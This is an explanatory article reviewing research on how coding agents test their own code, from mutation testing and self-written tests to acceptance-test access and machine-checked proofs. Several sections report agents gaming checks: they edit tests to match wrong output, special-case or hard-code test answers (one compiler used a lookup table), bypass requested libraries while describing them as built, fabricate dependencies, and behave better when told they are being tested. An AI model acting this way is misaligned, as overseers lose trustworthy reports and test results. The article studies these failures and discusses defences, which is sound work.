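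Meta has used language models to remove some of these obstacles. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (2025) describes ACH, which the company deployed on large industrial software. One model plants faults relevant to the software, another tries to discard those that don't change the program's behaviour, and the system then generates tests to catch the rest. The filter worked especially well after simple static checks had removed the obvious cases. ACH therefore uses mutation testing to produce new tests rather than to grade tests that people have written.

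Tests can get a high mutation score even when they check for the wrong results. Suppose the function wrongly uses `>=`, and a test checks that an order of exactly $100 costs $90, as in Phoenix's example. Changing `>=` to `>` would correct the function, but the test would then fail, and the tool would count this as a fault caught. Tests that require an exact error message can also score well, because any change to the message makes them fail, even a harmless one.

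*SWE-ABS* therefore also used mutants to look for unfair tests. Its mutants were alternative patches, and three language models voted on whether each was equivalent to the developers' repair. If a patch judged equivalent failed a new test, the test was considered too strict and a model loosened it. If a patch judged wrong passed, a model wrote another test to reject it. A wrong majority vote can make the tests too strict or too loose.

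## How well do coding agents test their own work?

The people who wrote a benchmark's hidden tests never saw the agent's patch. In an ordinary project, however, the agent often writes the tests for its own code, so if it misreads "over $100" as "$100 or more", the same mistake can get into both the code and the tests.

A test can also repeat a mistake when the agent has understood the request. Suppose the agent accidentally writes `>=` instead of `>` in the discount function. To find the expected price of a $100 order, it runs the function, gets $90 and copies that into the test. The test passes and can't reveal the mistake, because its expected value came from the function it checks. It can still help developers notice when a later change alters the result, but in this case it will fail when somebody corrects the function.

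A project's existing tests often don't run the code that an agent changes. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) found that existing tests ran 61.5% of the lines agents changed in Java projects and 27.0% in Python projects. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, the tests ran none of the changed lines.

### Tests that protect a fault

In *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026) measured how often generated tests treat a program's faulty behaviour as correct. They took 145 pull requests from three large Python projects (SciPy, Qiskit and pandas) and planted small faults in the changed code. They kept only faults that the project's own tests missed but another test could expose. Claude Haiku 4.5 then wrote a test for each faulty version, working from the old code, the faulty new code and the differences between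 them. The researchers ran each test on both the faulty and the correct version.

| Kind of test | On the faulty code | On the correct code | Share of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals the fault | Fails | Passes | 2.4–4.8% |
| Enforces the fault | Passes | Fails | 8.4–16.9% |
| Does not distinguish the versions | Passes | Passes | 41.4–69.5% |
| Invalid | Fails | Fails | 15.9–37.0% |

In one SciPy example, the planted fault reversed a check for a missing setting, so an ordinary call stopped with an error. The model wrote a test that passed only if the call produced that error.

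Many test generators keep only tests that pass on the current code, so they would discard the few tests that reveal a fault and keep the ones that enforce it. When Charoosaei and colleagues put the same faults into later versions of each project, 83% to 91% of the enforcing tests still enforced their fault at the end of the period studied. By then, the developers' own tests exposed 36% of these faults in SciPy, but only 6% in Qiskit and 8% in pandas.

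Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and it worked mainly from the code, so it had little evidence of what the developers wanted. The rates may be lower for an agent that has the user's request.

### Do more tests help?

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng et al., 2026) examined 5,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks by models from late 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote new test files for 83.6% of the tasks and GPT-5.2 for only 2.4%, but they solved similar shares, 74.4% and 71.8%. When the prompt asked GPT-5.2 to write test files, its total stayed at 359 of 500 tasks, with 27 newly solved and 27 no longer solved.

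Asking models not to write test files also made little difference to how many tasks they solved. Kimi K2 Thinking solved 13 fewer tasks and read 49% less text, while DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner solved 9 fewer and read 33% less. Neither drop in tasks solved was statistically significant, although Kimi's result is compatible with a drop of up to 6.4 percentage points. The agents could still run the project's existing tests or try out their code with quick commands, so the experiment did not compare testing with no testing.

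Many of the test files also checked little. On tasks where Opus 4.5 wrote test files, they contained about 20 statements per task that print a value and only 5 that compare a value with an expected one. Printing shows an agent what a program does, but the agent has to decide whether the output is right after seeing it.

*Beyond Test Presence* (2026), which analysed more than 200,000 files, found that agents and humans wrote roughly the same mix of strong and weak checks. The agents' tests were more often flaky, meaning that they can pass on one run and fail on the next with no change to the code. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that agents were more likely than humans to add mocks, which replace real components in a test. A mock behaves as the test's author expects the real component to behave, so it can hide a wrong belief about that component.

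### Luu's experiment with testing techniques

A better testing technique might help more than adding tests of the usual kind. In September 2026, the programmer Dan Luu published an experiment in which GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex, implemented the compression format Zstd in Rust. One prompt gave no advice on testing. Another 25 added a short instruction, such as "Use property-based testing", "Use Lean 4" or, as a joke, "Make no mistakes". In four further conditions, the agent had a skill, a file of instructions it can open when needed. Luu ran each condition 80 times at medium reasoning effort and 80 times at very high effort, for a total of about 4,800 runs, and counted the runs that passed every hidden test.

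Giving the agents no instruction scored well above average, and no named technique clearly beat it. "Make no mistakes" ranked slightly higher, but the agents behaved no differently with it, so Luu attributes the difference to chance. He found that agents told to use a named technique mostly wrote their usual unit tests and applied the technique only superficially.

Property-based testing checks a general rule, called a property, on generated inputs. For compression, a natural property is that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. Agents told to use the QuickCheck library checked only one property in 63 of 160 runs. Agents with a skill for another library, Hegel, added tests of this round trip, but not for the parts of Zstd where bugs were most common. Round-trip tests also pass if the compressor and decompressor contain matching mistakes, even though no other Zstd program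 can read the compressed file.

**Fuzz testing** runs a program on many random or altered inputs, often just to see whether it crashes. Random bytes are almost never a valid Zstd file, so the agents' programs rejected them at once and most of the code never ran. The agent generated structured inputs, which vary at random but follow the format, in only 10 of 160 runs. About half of those 10 runs found real bugs, some far from obvious.

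**Differential testing** means giving the same inputs to two or more implementations and investigating any difference in their outputs. None of the 160 agents wrote two full implementations. In 135 runs they compared something smaller, but most of the comparisons were trivial. Where a comparison might have revealed a bug, the agents wrote the same method twice, with the bug in both versions.

Agents that used proof tools mostly proved properties that had little to do with the bugs. One proof assumed that three numbers were within a range and concluded that two of them were. In another condition, many agents used a solver to prove properties of a calculation but still wrote the calculation incorrectly. They combined the constant `0x7F00` with a number using a bitwise "or" instead of adding it, which can give a different result.

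Poorly chosen test data also hid bugs. Zstd requires some data to be read in the reverse of the order it was written, and agents often got this wrong. Many of their tests used palindromic data, such as 3, 7, 3, which is the same in both directions. In one run, the agent identified the order as a risk, worked out the right answer separately and audited its code, but its test data was a palindrome and the bug survived. Zstd can also split data into four streams. Some agents made all four identical in their tests, so a program that confused one stream with another could still pass.

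### Writing the tests first

Willison recommended in March 2026 that agents use test-driven development, which means writing a failing test before the code that makes it pass. He had always found this tedious to do himself, but an agent's time costs little, and he now regards tests as "effectively free".

In Luu's experiment, an instruction to use test-driven development doubled the number of tests. Agents had a failing test before doing substantial work on the program in 67 of 160 runs, compared with none when they had no instruction. But their programs passed all the hidden tests less often than average. The programmer Yossi Kreinin suggested to Luu that this may be because it is hard to know before writing the code which cases will be difficult. Asking for Rust's ordinary test framework also doubled the number of tests at medium effort, without improving correctness.

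This is consistent with Willison's main complaint, which is about people who use coding agents and have no tests. Luu's agents wrote tests without being told to.

### What helped, and how much the ranking can show

Proptest, another property-based testing library, was more useful than most of the other tools. When a test fails, Proptest searches for a simpler input that also fails, which sometimes helped agents find a bug. Luu told some agents to use property-based testing without naming a library, and all of them picked Proptest. Both these agents and the ones told to use Proptest scored well above average.

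The highest score came from a skill that Luu wrote in about two minutes. In it, Luu told agents to list likely mistakes before coding, choose asymmetric examples on which the right and wrong readings give different results, and aim random inputs at interesting parts of the program. Luu also told them to work out risky results again in a fresh context, without looking at the code, but the agents almost never did this.

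Runs influenced by ECC, a much more popular skill, scored below average. ECC's overall result was almost as good as that of no instruction, but it included 7 runs that never opened the skill and 9 that opened it late, all of which passed every hidden test.

In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Luu warns against drawing strong conclusions from how the conditions ranked. The differences are noisy, and the ranking covers one model and one task, although test-driven development also did poorly in a smaller trial with an email protocol. The agents received one short instruction and no follow-up, whereas Luu says he often gets good tests by looking at an agent's work and adding a few sentences. He also says he prefers randomised testing, which he traces to his time at Centaur, a hardware company with virtually no hand-written tests. His examples of bad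 tests are stronger evidence than the scores, since a test that uses a palindrome as input can't detect a reversed order, regardless of who runs the experiment.

### Engineering programs that failed after self-testing

*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) found similar weaknesses when agents wrote code for finite element analysis, a method that calculates how an object bends or vibrates by dividing it into small pieces. Six models attempted each of 17 tasks five times in each of two agent set-ups, and could run and revise their code. Of the 1,020 attempts, 926 produced a submitted program. The benchmark's checks failed 249 of those programs, although the agents had done some checking of their own in every case.

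| Weakness in the agent's checks | Share of the 249 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too few kinds of case | 73.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol tested a program only on a perfect cube, and it failed on a distorted shape |
| Only general properties | 70.3% | GLM-5.2 took the symmetry of a matrix, among other things, as confirmation that its method was right |
| Same error in program and test | 28.5% | Kimi K3 misinterpreted a material parameter in both |
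| Test changed to fit the program | 12.0% | Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress with one that matched its wrong output |
| Program changed after the last test | 6.0% | GPT-5.6 Luna revised a formula after its tests had passed, and the new version was wrong |
| Checks too lenient to fail | 4.4% | GPT-5.6 Luna allowed an error larger than the expected movement, so a result of zero would have passed |

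The shares add up to more than 100% because many cases had several weaknesses. They are approximate because language models did the sorting. Three judges chose identical labels for only 104 cases, and another model chose the labels for the rest. Hamdi and colleagues sorted only the failures. Agents that submitted correct programs may have tested them just as narrowly, so the table doesn't show how much each weakness raises the risk of a wrong program.

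Skill at writing code was also a poor predictor of skill at writing tests. In a separate part of the study, 15 models wrote programs and tests without running any code. Claude Fable 5.1 was the best programmer, with 87.1% of its programs correct, but 49.9% of its tests accepted the correct program and rejected the faulty ones prepared for the task. GPT-5.6 Luna got 54.1% of its programs right, but 74.3% of its tests met that standard.

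### Checks that reject correct programs

An agent's tests can also be too strict, and if its own program happens to pass them, the agent may not notice. Two benchmarks from October 2026 therefore have agents write checks, then run them on programs the agents have not seen.

*SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) contains 291 tasks from 13 Python projects. In each task, the agent receives one requirement, the project's code and an implementation of the feature. It must write checks for the requirement and choose inputs to run them on. The checks should reject a program that breaks it in a way the project's own tests miss, and accept every program in the task that satisfies the requirement.

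| Agent | Rejected the wrong program | Rejected an acceptable program | Got every program right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.8% | 23.0% | 61.9% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | 65.3% | 20.6% | 50.2% |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek V4 Pro | 66.7% | 26.8% | 45.0% |
| OpenCode with GLM-5.3 | 74.2% | 15.1% | 62.9% |

Better inputs would have fixed only some of these failures. When Zhong and colleagues supplied inputs known to expose the violations, Opus 5's and DeepSeek's checks still missed roughly three quarters of the violations they had originally missed.

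The false alarms are less serious than they look because the "acceptable" programs include some that satisfy the requirement in question but deliberately break another. On a subset of 100 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol raised false alarms on 21 but rejected the fully correct program on only 4. A developer would want to reject most of the other programs anyway, though for a different reason.

The checks became much worse when the agent was shown an incorrect implementation. On the same 100 tasks, the number on which the agent's check judged every program correctly fell from 65 to 46 for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 52 to 21 for Opus 5. When a check rejected the program the agent had been shown, the agent had to decide whether the check or the program was wrong. Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 usually blamed the check and caught far fewer violations. GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek usually blamed the program and caught nearly as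 many violations as before, but they now rejected the fully correct program on 29 and 41 tasks, respectively.

Agents also write overly strict checks when they have no implementation to copy. In Yin, Chen and colleagues' *VerifierBench* (2026), an agent sees only the task and its environment, and writes a verifier, a program that must accept every valid solution and reject the rest. Of the 222 tasks, 47 involve changing code, while the others involve work such as making the right calls to a customer service system. All 19 models were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. The best, GPT-6 Astra, rejected 94.6% of the invalid solutions and accepted 67.4% of the valid ones. On a scale where accepting or rejecting everything scores 0 and a perfect verifier scores 100, the models ranged from 10.6 to 62.1.

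Most of the false rejections that Yin and colleagues analysed came from verifiers that rejected every solution to their task. Testing these verifiers on one correct solution would have exposed the problem, so the researchers examined 16 overly strict verifiers to see why the agents had missed it. In eight cases, the agent never got any correct solution to pass and submitted the verifier anyway. In the other eight, it tried only solutions that fitted its own assumptions. For a bug in the plotting library Matplotlib, for example, two verifiers rejected any change to a folder where a repair was allowed. The agent's trial patches all changed other folders, so they passed, but both verifiers rejected all four valid patches in the hidden cases.

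A check built around one solution can accept that solution's mistakes and reject other correct solutions. An agent that runs the check only on its own program finds neither problem, because its program passes.

### Giving the tests to somebody else

One remedy is to write the tests without seeing the code. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma (2026) used a collection of real bugs and asked models to work out the expected results from written requirements alone. Their answers agreed more closely with the requirements than with the program under test, although accuracy varied a lot across bugs and models.

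Hamdi and colleagues split coding and testing between two agents with separate conversations. The tester received the task and a compiled version of the program, but not its source code. It kept its tests from one version to the next, sent written feedback to the coder, and decided when to submit.

| Set-up | Programs correct | Estimated chance that three attempts all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra alone, one response | 82.4% | 68.8% |
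| Claude Fable 5.1 alone, one response | 87.1% | 79.4% |
| Fable codes, Astra tests | 88.2% | 84.7% |
| Astra codes, Fable tests | 92.9% | 88.8% |

In one task on rubber-like materials, Fable's first program matched a known solution almost exactly. Astra tried other loads and shapes and found errors. It then moved the whole boundary by the same amount. The interior point should have moved by that amount too, but it did not. Fable traced this to a wrong derivative, and the corrected program passed all 27 of Astra's tests and the benchmark's own checks.

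The comparison can't show how much of the gain came from separating the roles, because the pairs could run their code and revise it many times, while the single models had one response and couldn't run anything. Letting Claude Opus 5 run code raised its score from 78.8% to 85.9%, even though it was working alone. Hamdi and colleagues call for a comparison that gives single agents and pairs the same amount of compute.

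Other evidence on separate contexts is mixed. When Luu asked agents to audit their finished code, 151 of 160 reported an issue and changed something, but on average their programs were about as good as those from agents given no extra instruction. Agents often repeated in the audit the mistake they had made in the code. The 42 runs that used an independent agent for the audit did worse than the rest, perhaps because agents asked for help when the work was already going badly.

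People can divide the work in the same way. In September 2026, Willison described how he and Alex Garcia responded to a security audit. For most issues, one of them used a coding agent to write tests that demonstrated the problem, and the other used an agent running a different model to write the fix. Willison found this extremely productive, but he did not measure the effect.

Human direction can also improve the tests that agents write, though here too the evidence is anecdotal. The programmer Jamie Brandon told Luu about a project in which he asked agents for snapshot tests, which compare a program's output with a saved correct copy. The agents wrote unit tests and called them snapshot tests. On another project, he got reasonable tests of the whole program only after moving the tests into a separate package and writing rules requiring the agents to keep them there.

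## What changes when the agent can run the acceptance tests while it works?

Teams use acceptance tests to decide whether to accept a piece of work. If someone other than the agent writes them, they avoid some of the weaknesses of self-written tests. An agent that can run them while it works learns what is unfinished, and usually continues until nearly everything passes. But it can reach a high score without delivering what was requested, and the score then doesn't show that anything is missing.

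### Rebuilding a data table

*Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026), a Microsoft paper, compared agents with and without access to the tests. The agents had to rebuild a data table from Fluent UI, Microsoft's collection of ready-made parts for web pages, using the web framework Angular instead of the original's React. The original's source code, about 5,800 lines, served as the specification.

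The agent had to deliver a library of components that other developers can import into their own applications. The instructions specified "standalone, reusable building blocks" and ruled out "monolithic demos".

Ma and colleagues scored the results with 222 tests that operate a web browser, for example by clicking a column header and checking that the rows change order. A browser can only show a component as part of a page, so the tests need a demo page that uses the library. The React original passes all 222, and a correct Angular library would too.

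The agents were GitHub's Copilot CLI running Claude Opus 4.7 and the same tool running GPT-5.5. Each attempted the task three times under each of three conditions, for 18 runs in total. In the first condition, the agent had no access to the tests. In the second, it could run them at any time and see each test's name and result, but not its code. The instructions included a warning to use the tests "as a development aid, not as the goal". The third condition dropped this warning and some other guidance, and added an instruction to finish when the tests passed and the agent had covered what the task required.

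The table shows how many tests passed in each run. A dagger (†) means the demo page did some of the library's work itself.

| Access to the tests | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 177, 165, 189 | 148, 166, 173 |
| Yes, with the warning | 222, 222, 222 | 221†, 222†, 161 |
| Yes, without the warning | 222, 222†, 222† | 222†, 221†, 221† |

Without the tests, the agents delivered real libraries that lacked between 33 and 74 of the tested behaviours. They had checked their work with their own unit tests, which did not cover the interactive parts. One agent considered testing in a browser, decided its unit tests were enough, and missed 33 behaviours.

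With access to the acceptance tests, 11 of the 12 runs scored 221 or 222. The exception was a GPT-5.5 run that read the help text for the test command but never ran the tests.

### Disabling the library to see whether a test fails

Ma and colleagues then audited four features in each of these 12 runs: selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and moving around the table by keyboard. They looked for the code behind each feature in the library and checked whether the demo page called it. There were three possible verdicts:

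- **In use:** the demo page calls the library's code.
- **Unused:** the library has code for the feature, but the demo page has its own copy and never calls the library's.
- **Missing:** the library has no working code for the feature, which exists only in the demo page.

Of the 48 verdicts, 12 were "unused" and 8 were "missing". They came from seven of the 12 runs.

To confirm the verdicts, the researchers replaced a feature's library code with code that does nothing, then reran that feature's tests. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 resize tests still passed because the page was using its own copy. In a Claude run where the page used the library, 12 of the 29 failed. Disabling any of the 12 unused features changed no test result, while disabling each of three features in use, including Claude's resizing, made tests fail.

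This is mutation testing with a much larger fault than usual, the removal of a whole feature. It takes one edit and one test run per feature, but it cannot show whether the disabled code was any good. A score of 222 is no evidence that an unused library works, although the library might work perfectly.

Gao applied a similar method in reverse to a patch for pytest, a Python testing tool. Qwen3-Coder had edited a function next to the one that needed repair and deleted the edited function's return value, so pytest crashed at start-up and none of the four checks could run. When Gao restored only the return value, all four checks ran, but the one for the requested repair failed.

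### What the agents left out

Claude kept all four features in use in four of its six runs with test access, including all three runs with the warning. GPT-5.5 bypassed the library in all five runs where it ran the tests. One of those runs delivered a single 1,758-line file and no library, although the agent's final message listed "standalone table primitives, sorting, selection, resizing" among the things it had built.

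The warning may have helped Claude, but there are too few runs to tell. Only two of its six runs bypassed the library, both without the warning, and that split would happen by chance one time in five if the warning had no effect. GPT-5.5 bypassed the library with and without the warning.

Keyboard navigation stayed in the library in 10 of the 11 runs where the agent wrote its own demo page. The instructions specified keyboard navigation as directives, which a developer attaches to page elements, and sorting and selection as services, which the page's code has to call. Ma and colleagues suggest this difference might explain the pattern, but did not test it.

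Even when Claude's library was in use, other parts of the work were missing. Without access to the acceptance tests, all three Claude runs included strict type checking, 10 or 11 files of unit tests and the manifest that Angular needs to package a library for publication. In the six runs with access, Claude wrote no manifests or unit tests and turned on strict type checking only once. GPT-5.5 also wrote no unit tests in its six runs with access. Claude often chose a different build tool in these runs, which may account for some of the missing manifests. But the request was for a "production-grade" library, and anyone who had to publish or maintain it would want the manifest, unit tests and strict type checking.

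### Cheating, a faulty test or neither?

Ma and colleagues argue that the agents did not cheat and that the tests were not at fault. The agents could not read the tests' code, and every test checked something the original table does. The paper therefore calls this behaviour "building to the test" and distinguishes it from reward hacking, in which an AI system gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

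The defence of the tests covers only the error of rejecting correct work. These tests would not reject a correct library, but they accept a demo page with no library behind it, which the written instructions ruled out. This is an evaluation gap as defined earlier, because the suite does not check one of the main requirements, even though each test is sound.

The paper is less consistent about whether the agents cheated. Its introduction states that they did not, but its discussion calls copying the tested behaviour into the demo page an "integrity failure" and cites the agents' stated plans, such as one GPT-5.5 agent's plan to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe". The discussion also considers a simpler explanation, that the agents did not realise what they had left out. Its evidence is that their final messages described libraries missing from the code, but an agent that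 knew about the omission could have written the same messages.

The need for a demo page makes the cause harder to identify. Agents that ran the tests had to build a page for them, so they could put each feature in either the library or the page. Agents without access supplied no page that the tests could use, so the researchers wrote one for each library and connected it to the library's code. The audit therefore could not have found a bypass in those six runs, or in the GPT-5.5 run that never ran the tests. The agents' plans suggest that they focused on the page because of the test results, but building any demo might have had some of the same effect. A fourth condition, in which agents build a demo page but never see a test result, would help separate the two effects.

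The handwritten pages also affected the scores. One of them originally supplied keyboard behaviour that the library lacked, and removing that behaviour from the page lowered the run's score from 170 to 148. Errors of this size could not explain most of the difference between the scores with and without the tests.

The experiment covered one task and one product, with three runs per condition. It shows that agents can build to the test, but it is too small to show how often they do, a question Ma and colleagues leave open.

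### How often do agents take shortcuts?

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measured how often agents pass tests by violating the request. It altered tests to contradict the request, for example by requiring a prime-number function to classify 7 as not prime. The agents were told to follow the request and to stop if the tests were wrong, so any pass meant that an agent had disobeyed its instructions. With one expected result changed in each SWE-bench task, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks. On short, self-contained problems, it passed 2.9%. Some agents edited the tests, while others wrote code that treated the tested inputs as special cases.

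These rates come from tasks that no agent could pass honestly. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) used 30 tasks that an agent could complete properly, ranging from a small file reader to an operating system kernel. The agents could run tests of individual features, but the researchers withheld tests that combined those features. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 passed nearly all the visible tests but scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the withheld ones. The worst gaps were much larger on big programs than on small ones.

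The most extreme case was a C compiler. Codex produced a version that looked up its answers in a 2,900-line table of the visible test programs and their correct outputs. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the withheld ones. An earlier version from the same run was a genuine compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the withheld ones. The software managing the run chose between versions by their visible scores, so it kept the version with the table.

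Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, but deliberate exploits were rare in their own inspection. In a typical failure, an agent wrote separate code for each kind of database query, and the pieces did not work together. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) points out that the gap is a difference in test results, not a direct observation of altered tests or hard-coded answers. Combining features may also be harder than building each one separately, in which case an honest but limited agent would show a gap too.

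Later in 2026, *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) gave 14 agent configurations small projects in which a shortcut produced work that looked finished but failed a hidden check. In 12 attempts each, most configurations never reported the job as done after taking the shortcut. But an agent that did so 20% of the time would still have about a 7% chance of never doing it in 12 attempts.

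*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gives the newest figures, from an unfinished benchmark of tasks designed to tempt models into shortcuts. In early results, Claude Fable 5.2 took shortcuts in about 10% of attempts, and Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model, did so in about 30%.

Fable 5.2's low rate may partly reflect an ability to detect tests. On one task where Fable 5.2 often took the shortcut, peralice added a line identifying the task as part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's shortcut rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the older Fable 5.1's barely changed, from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also exploited a flawed scorer on a task from another benchmark. peralice, who spent only a couple of days on this work, calls all of it very tentative.

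These studies cannot be combined into a trend, because passing the tests honestly was impossible in one and only less convenient in others. They do suggest that the rate of cheating depends heavily on the task as well as the model.

### Clearer instructions and a way to stop

Instructions are the easiest remedy to apply, but their effect varies widely. *ImpossibleBench* included short problems whose tests contradicted one another. GPT-5 passed 92% of these with a looser prompt and 1% with a strict one that told it to stop and explain any faulty test. On SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, a strict prompt lowered GPT-5's pass rate only from 66% to 54%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%.

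Zhong and colleagues then gave agents a phrase they could use to end the task and call for a human. On the SWE-bench tasks, the rate fell from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for OpenAI's o3, but Opus 4.1 improved much less.

*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* studied agents that set up existing software and sometimes replaced a missing component with a fake one. Telling the agents not to do this made it less common, but some broke the rule just after quoting it. The samples were small.

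### Withholding or changing the tests

An agent can work towards a test without seeing its code. The agents that rebuilt the data table did so when they could see only test names and results. Withholding a test therefore means hiding its result as well as its code.

When Zhong and colleagues hid the altered tests, agents passed almost none of them, partly because an agent is unlikely to produce the wrong answer a test requires without seeing the test. Hiding the tests also lowered the agents' scores on the original, fair tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved those scores. This worked well against cheating by Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by changing tests, but it did not stop agents from writing special cases to pass them.

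A team can let the agent run some tests and withhold others for the final decision, as *SpecBench* does. This detects a shortcut but doesn't prevent it, and the withheld tests become less informative each time somebody tells the agent which ones it failed. Showing the agent the harder tests is not a reliable substitute for withholding them. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 on a database task, but it grew by 25 points on the C compiler and hardly changed on several other tasks.

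The withheld tests can come from another agent. In *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026), a verifier in a fresh context designed its first checks from the specification alone, then added more after seeing the code. It detected more of the 46 planted faults than the builder's own tests did, and rarely rejected correct behaviour.

Changing the tests between runs should work against memorised answers, though none of these studies tried it. The table of C programs failed on every program it had not seen, and unpredictable values would have exposed the key-value store that recalculated its data. Fresh data would not have exposed the missing Angular libraries, because the demo pages could sort any rows they received.

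### Checking the structure and keeping the feedback

An audit like Ma and colleagues' catches a missing library, and a script reproduces all 48 verdicts from the delivered code. But somebody first has to decide which features belong in the library and find the demo page, whose location varied between runs. An audit of sorting and selection would also miss a fault in a part nobody thought to list.

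Another option is to run the acceptance tests through a demo page that the agent did not write. The tests would then fail if the library were missing. Ma and colleagues did this for the runs without test access, but each agent had chosen its own names for the sorting and selection services, so connecting a library to the page took up to 382 lines of code. A team that specified those names in advance could reuse one page for every attempt.

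These checks let a team keep the benefits of feedback. In *ImpossibleBench*, letting agents submit repeatedly and see which tests failed raised their average score on fair SWE-bench tasks from 80% to 83%. It also raised the share of contradictory tasks they passed from 33% to 38%. At these rates, if a fraction q of a team's tasks have tests that contradict the request, feedback adds 3 × (1 − q) correct solutions and 5 × q violations (passes on contradictory tasks) per 100 tasks. It adds more correct solutions than violations when q is below 37.5%. If the team considers one violation as bad as ten missed solutions, that threshold falls to about 6%.

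The benefit was much larger for the data table. Claude never passed more than 189 tests without access to them and always passed 222 with it, relying on the library in four of those six runs. Some of the improvement may come from extra effort, since the runs with access took 65 to 221 minutes, compared with 17 to 27 minutes for those without. But the agent decided when to stop, and it stopped early when it didn't have the failing tests.

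## What does a machine-checked proof add, and what does it leave open?

A test, even one hidden from the agent, checks only the inputs it runs. A machine-checked proof can cover every input, and a computer can confirm it without relying on the agent that wrote it. But it shows only that the program meets a formal specification, which may be wrong or require less than the user asked for. The proof also depends on assumptions about the compiler and the machine.

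### What a verifier checks

A formal specification of a function usually consists of a precondition, which states which inputs the function must handle, and a postcondition, which its output must satisfy. The author, human or AI, supplies a program and a certificate. *P³* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) requires the certificate to let a verifier establish that, for every input satisfying the precondition, the program finishes and returns an output satisfying the postcondition. The proof guarantees nothing about other inputs.

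In Dafny, a programming language built for verification, and Verus, a verifier for Rust, the certificate is a set of annotations in the code. An automated solver tries to confirm the logical conditions that follow from them. In Lean, the certificate is an explicit proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step.

Here is a Dafny program that finds the largest number in a list:

```dafny
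predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, r: int) {
  r in nums && forall i :: 0 <= i < |nums| ==> nums[i] <= r
}

method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (r: int)
  requires |nums| > 0
  ensures MaxCorrect(nums, r)
{
  r := nums[0];
  for i := 1 to |nums|
    invariant r in nums
    invariant forall j :: 0 <= j < i ==> nums[j] <= r
  {
    if nums[i] > r { r := nums[i]; }
  }
}
```

The `requires` line gives the precondition, that the list is not empty. The `ensures` line gives the postcondition using the predicate `MaxCorrect`, which is true if the result `r` is in the list and no number in the list is larger. Both conditions are needed to allow only one answer, because a program that always returned the first number would satisfy the first, and one that returned some number bigger than everything in the list would satisfy the second.

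The two `invariant` lines require that, before each pass through the loop, `r` is in the list and is at least as large as every number examined so far. Dafny checks that both invariants hold before the first pass, that each pass preserves them, and that they imply the postcondition when the loop ends. These checks cover lists of every length.

Now suppose the specification is weaker and the program does no work:

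```dafny
predicate MaxCorrect(nums: seq<int>, r: int) {
  r >= 0
}

method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (r: int)
  requires |nums| > 0
  ensures MaxCorrect(nums, r)
{
  r := 0;
}
```

This version follows an example in *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026). It returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7, and Dafny accepts it because the specification only requires the result to be at least 0. A single unit test that expects 7 would reject it. Dafny would also reject the correct program under this specification, because the largest number in a list can be negative.

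### Three questions about a verified program

Vempaty and colleagues argue that a single "verified" rate combines the answers to three questions:

- Did the verifier accept the program?
- Does the proof refer to the specification?
- Does the specification capture the requirement?

For the program that always returns 0, the answers are yes, yes and no. The third question concerns the requirement gap, which the verifier cannot check.

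To measure the second, they wrote a quick automatic check that passes a method if at least one `ensures` clause names a predicate or function defined in the specification. They applied it to a pipeline by Yue Li, Zetzsche and Somayyajula (2025), which writes a program in Dafny, verifies it and converts it to Python. They reproduced this pipeline with Claude Opus 4.7 and ran it ten times on each problem in three benchmarks of short programming tasks.

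| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs the verifier accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
| Accepted programs whose postcondition refers to the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

Most of the accepted programs had no postcondition, probably because the example in the pipeline's prompt has none. That example lists expected results in `expect` statements instead, which Dafny assumes are true during verification and checks only when the program runs. Acceptance therefore showed, for example, that a program would finish, but not that it would return the right answer.

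On HumanEval, 92.6% of all attempts passed the original tests, but only 1,270 passed the expanded EvalPlus tests. At least 355 of the 1,625 accepted programs (22%) therefore failed the expanded tests.

Vempaty and colleagues warn that a proof with a missing reference is not necessarily empty. A postcondition written directly into the method, such as `ensures r == 2 * x`, can be meaningful and still fail their check, while a named predicate that is always true passes. The 1.9% may therefore understate how many of the proofs established something useful about the result. The 5.3% that have any postcondition is a more generous count, though some of these may be trivial.

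Their own pipeline, VCG, rejects any component whose proof does not refer to the specification. It also used Opus 4.7, and its programs still failed hidden tests:

| Benchmark | Fully verified programs | Failed hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| MBPP-Rust | 1,080 | 124 (11.5%) |
| VeriContest, LeetCode problems | 1,545 | 229 (14.8%) |

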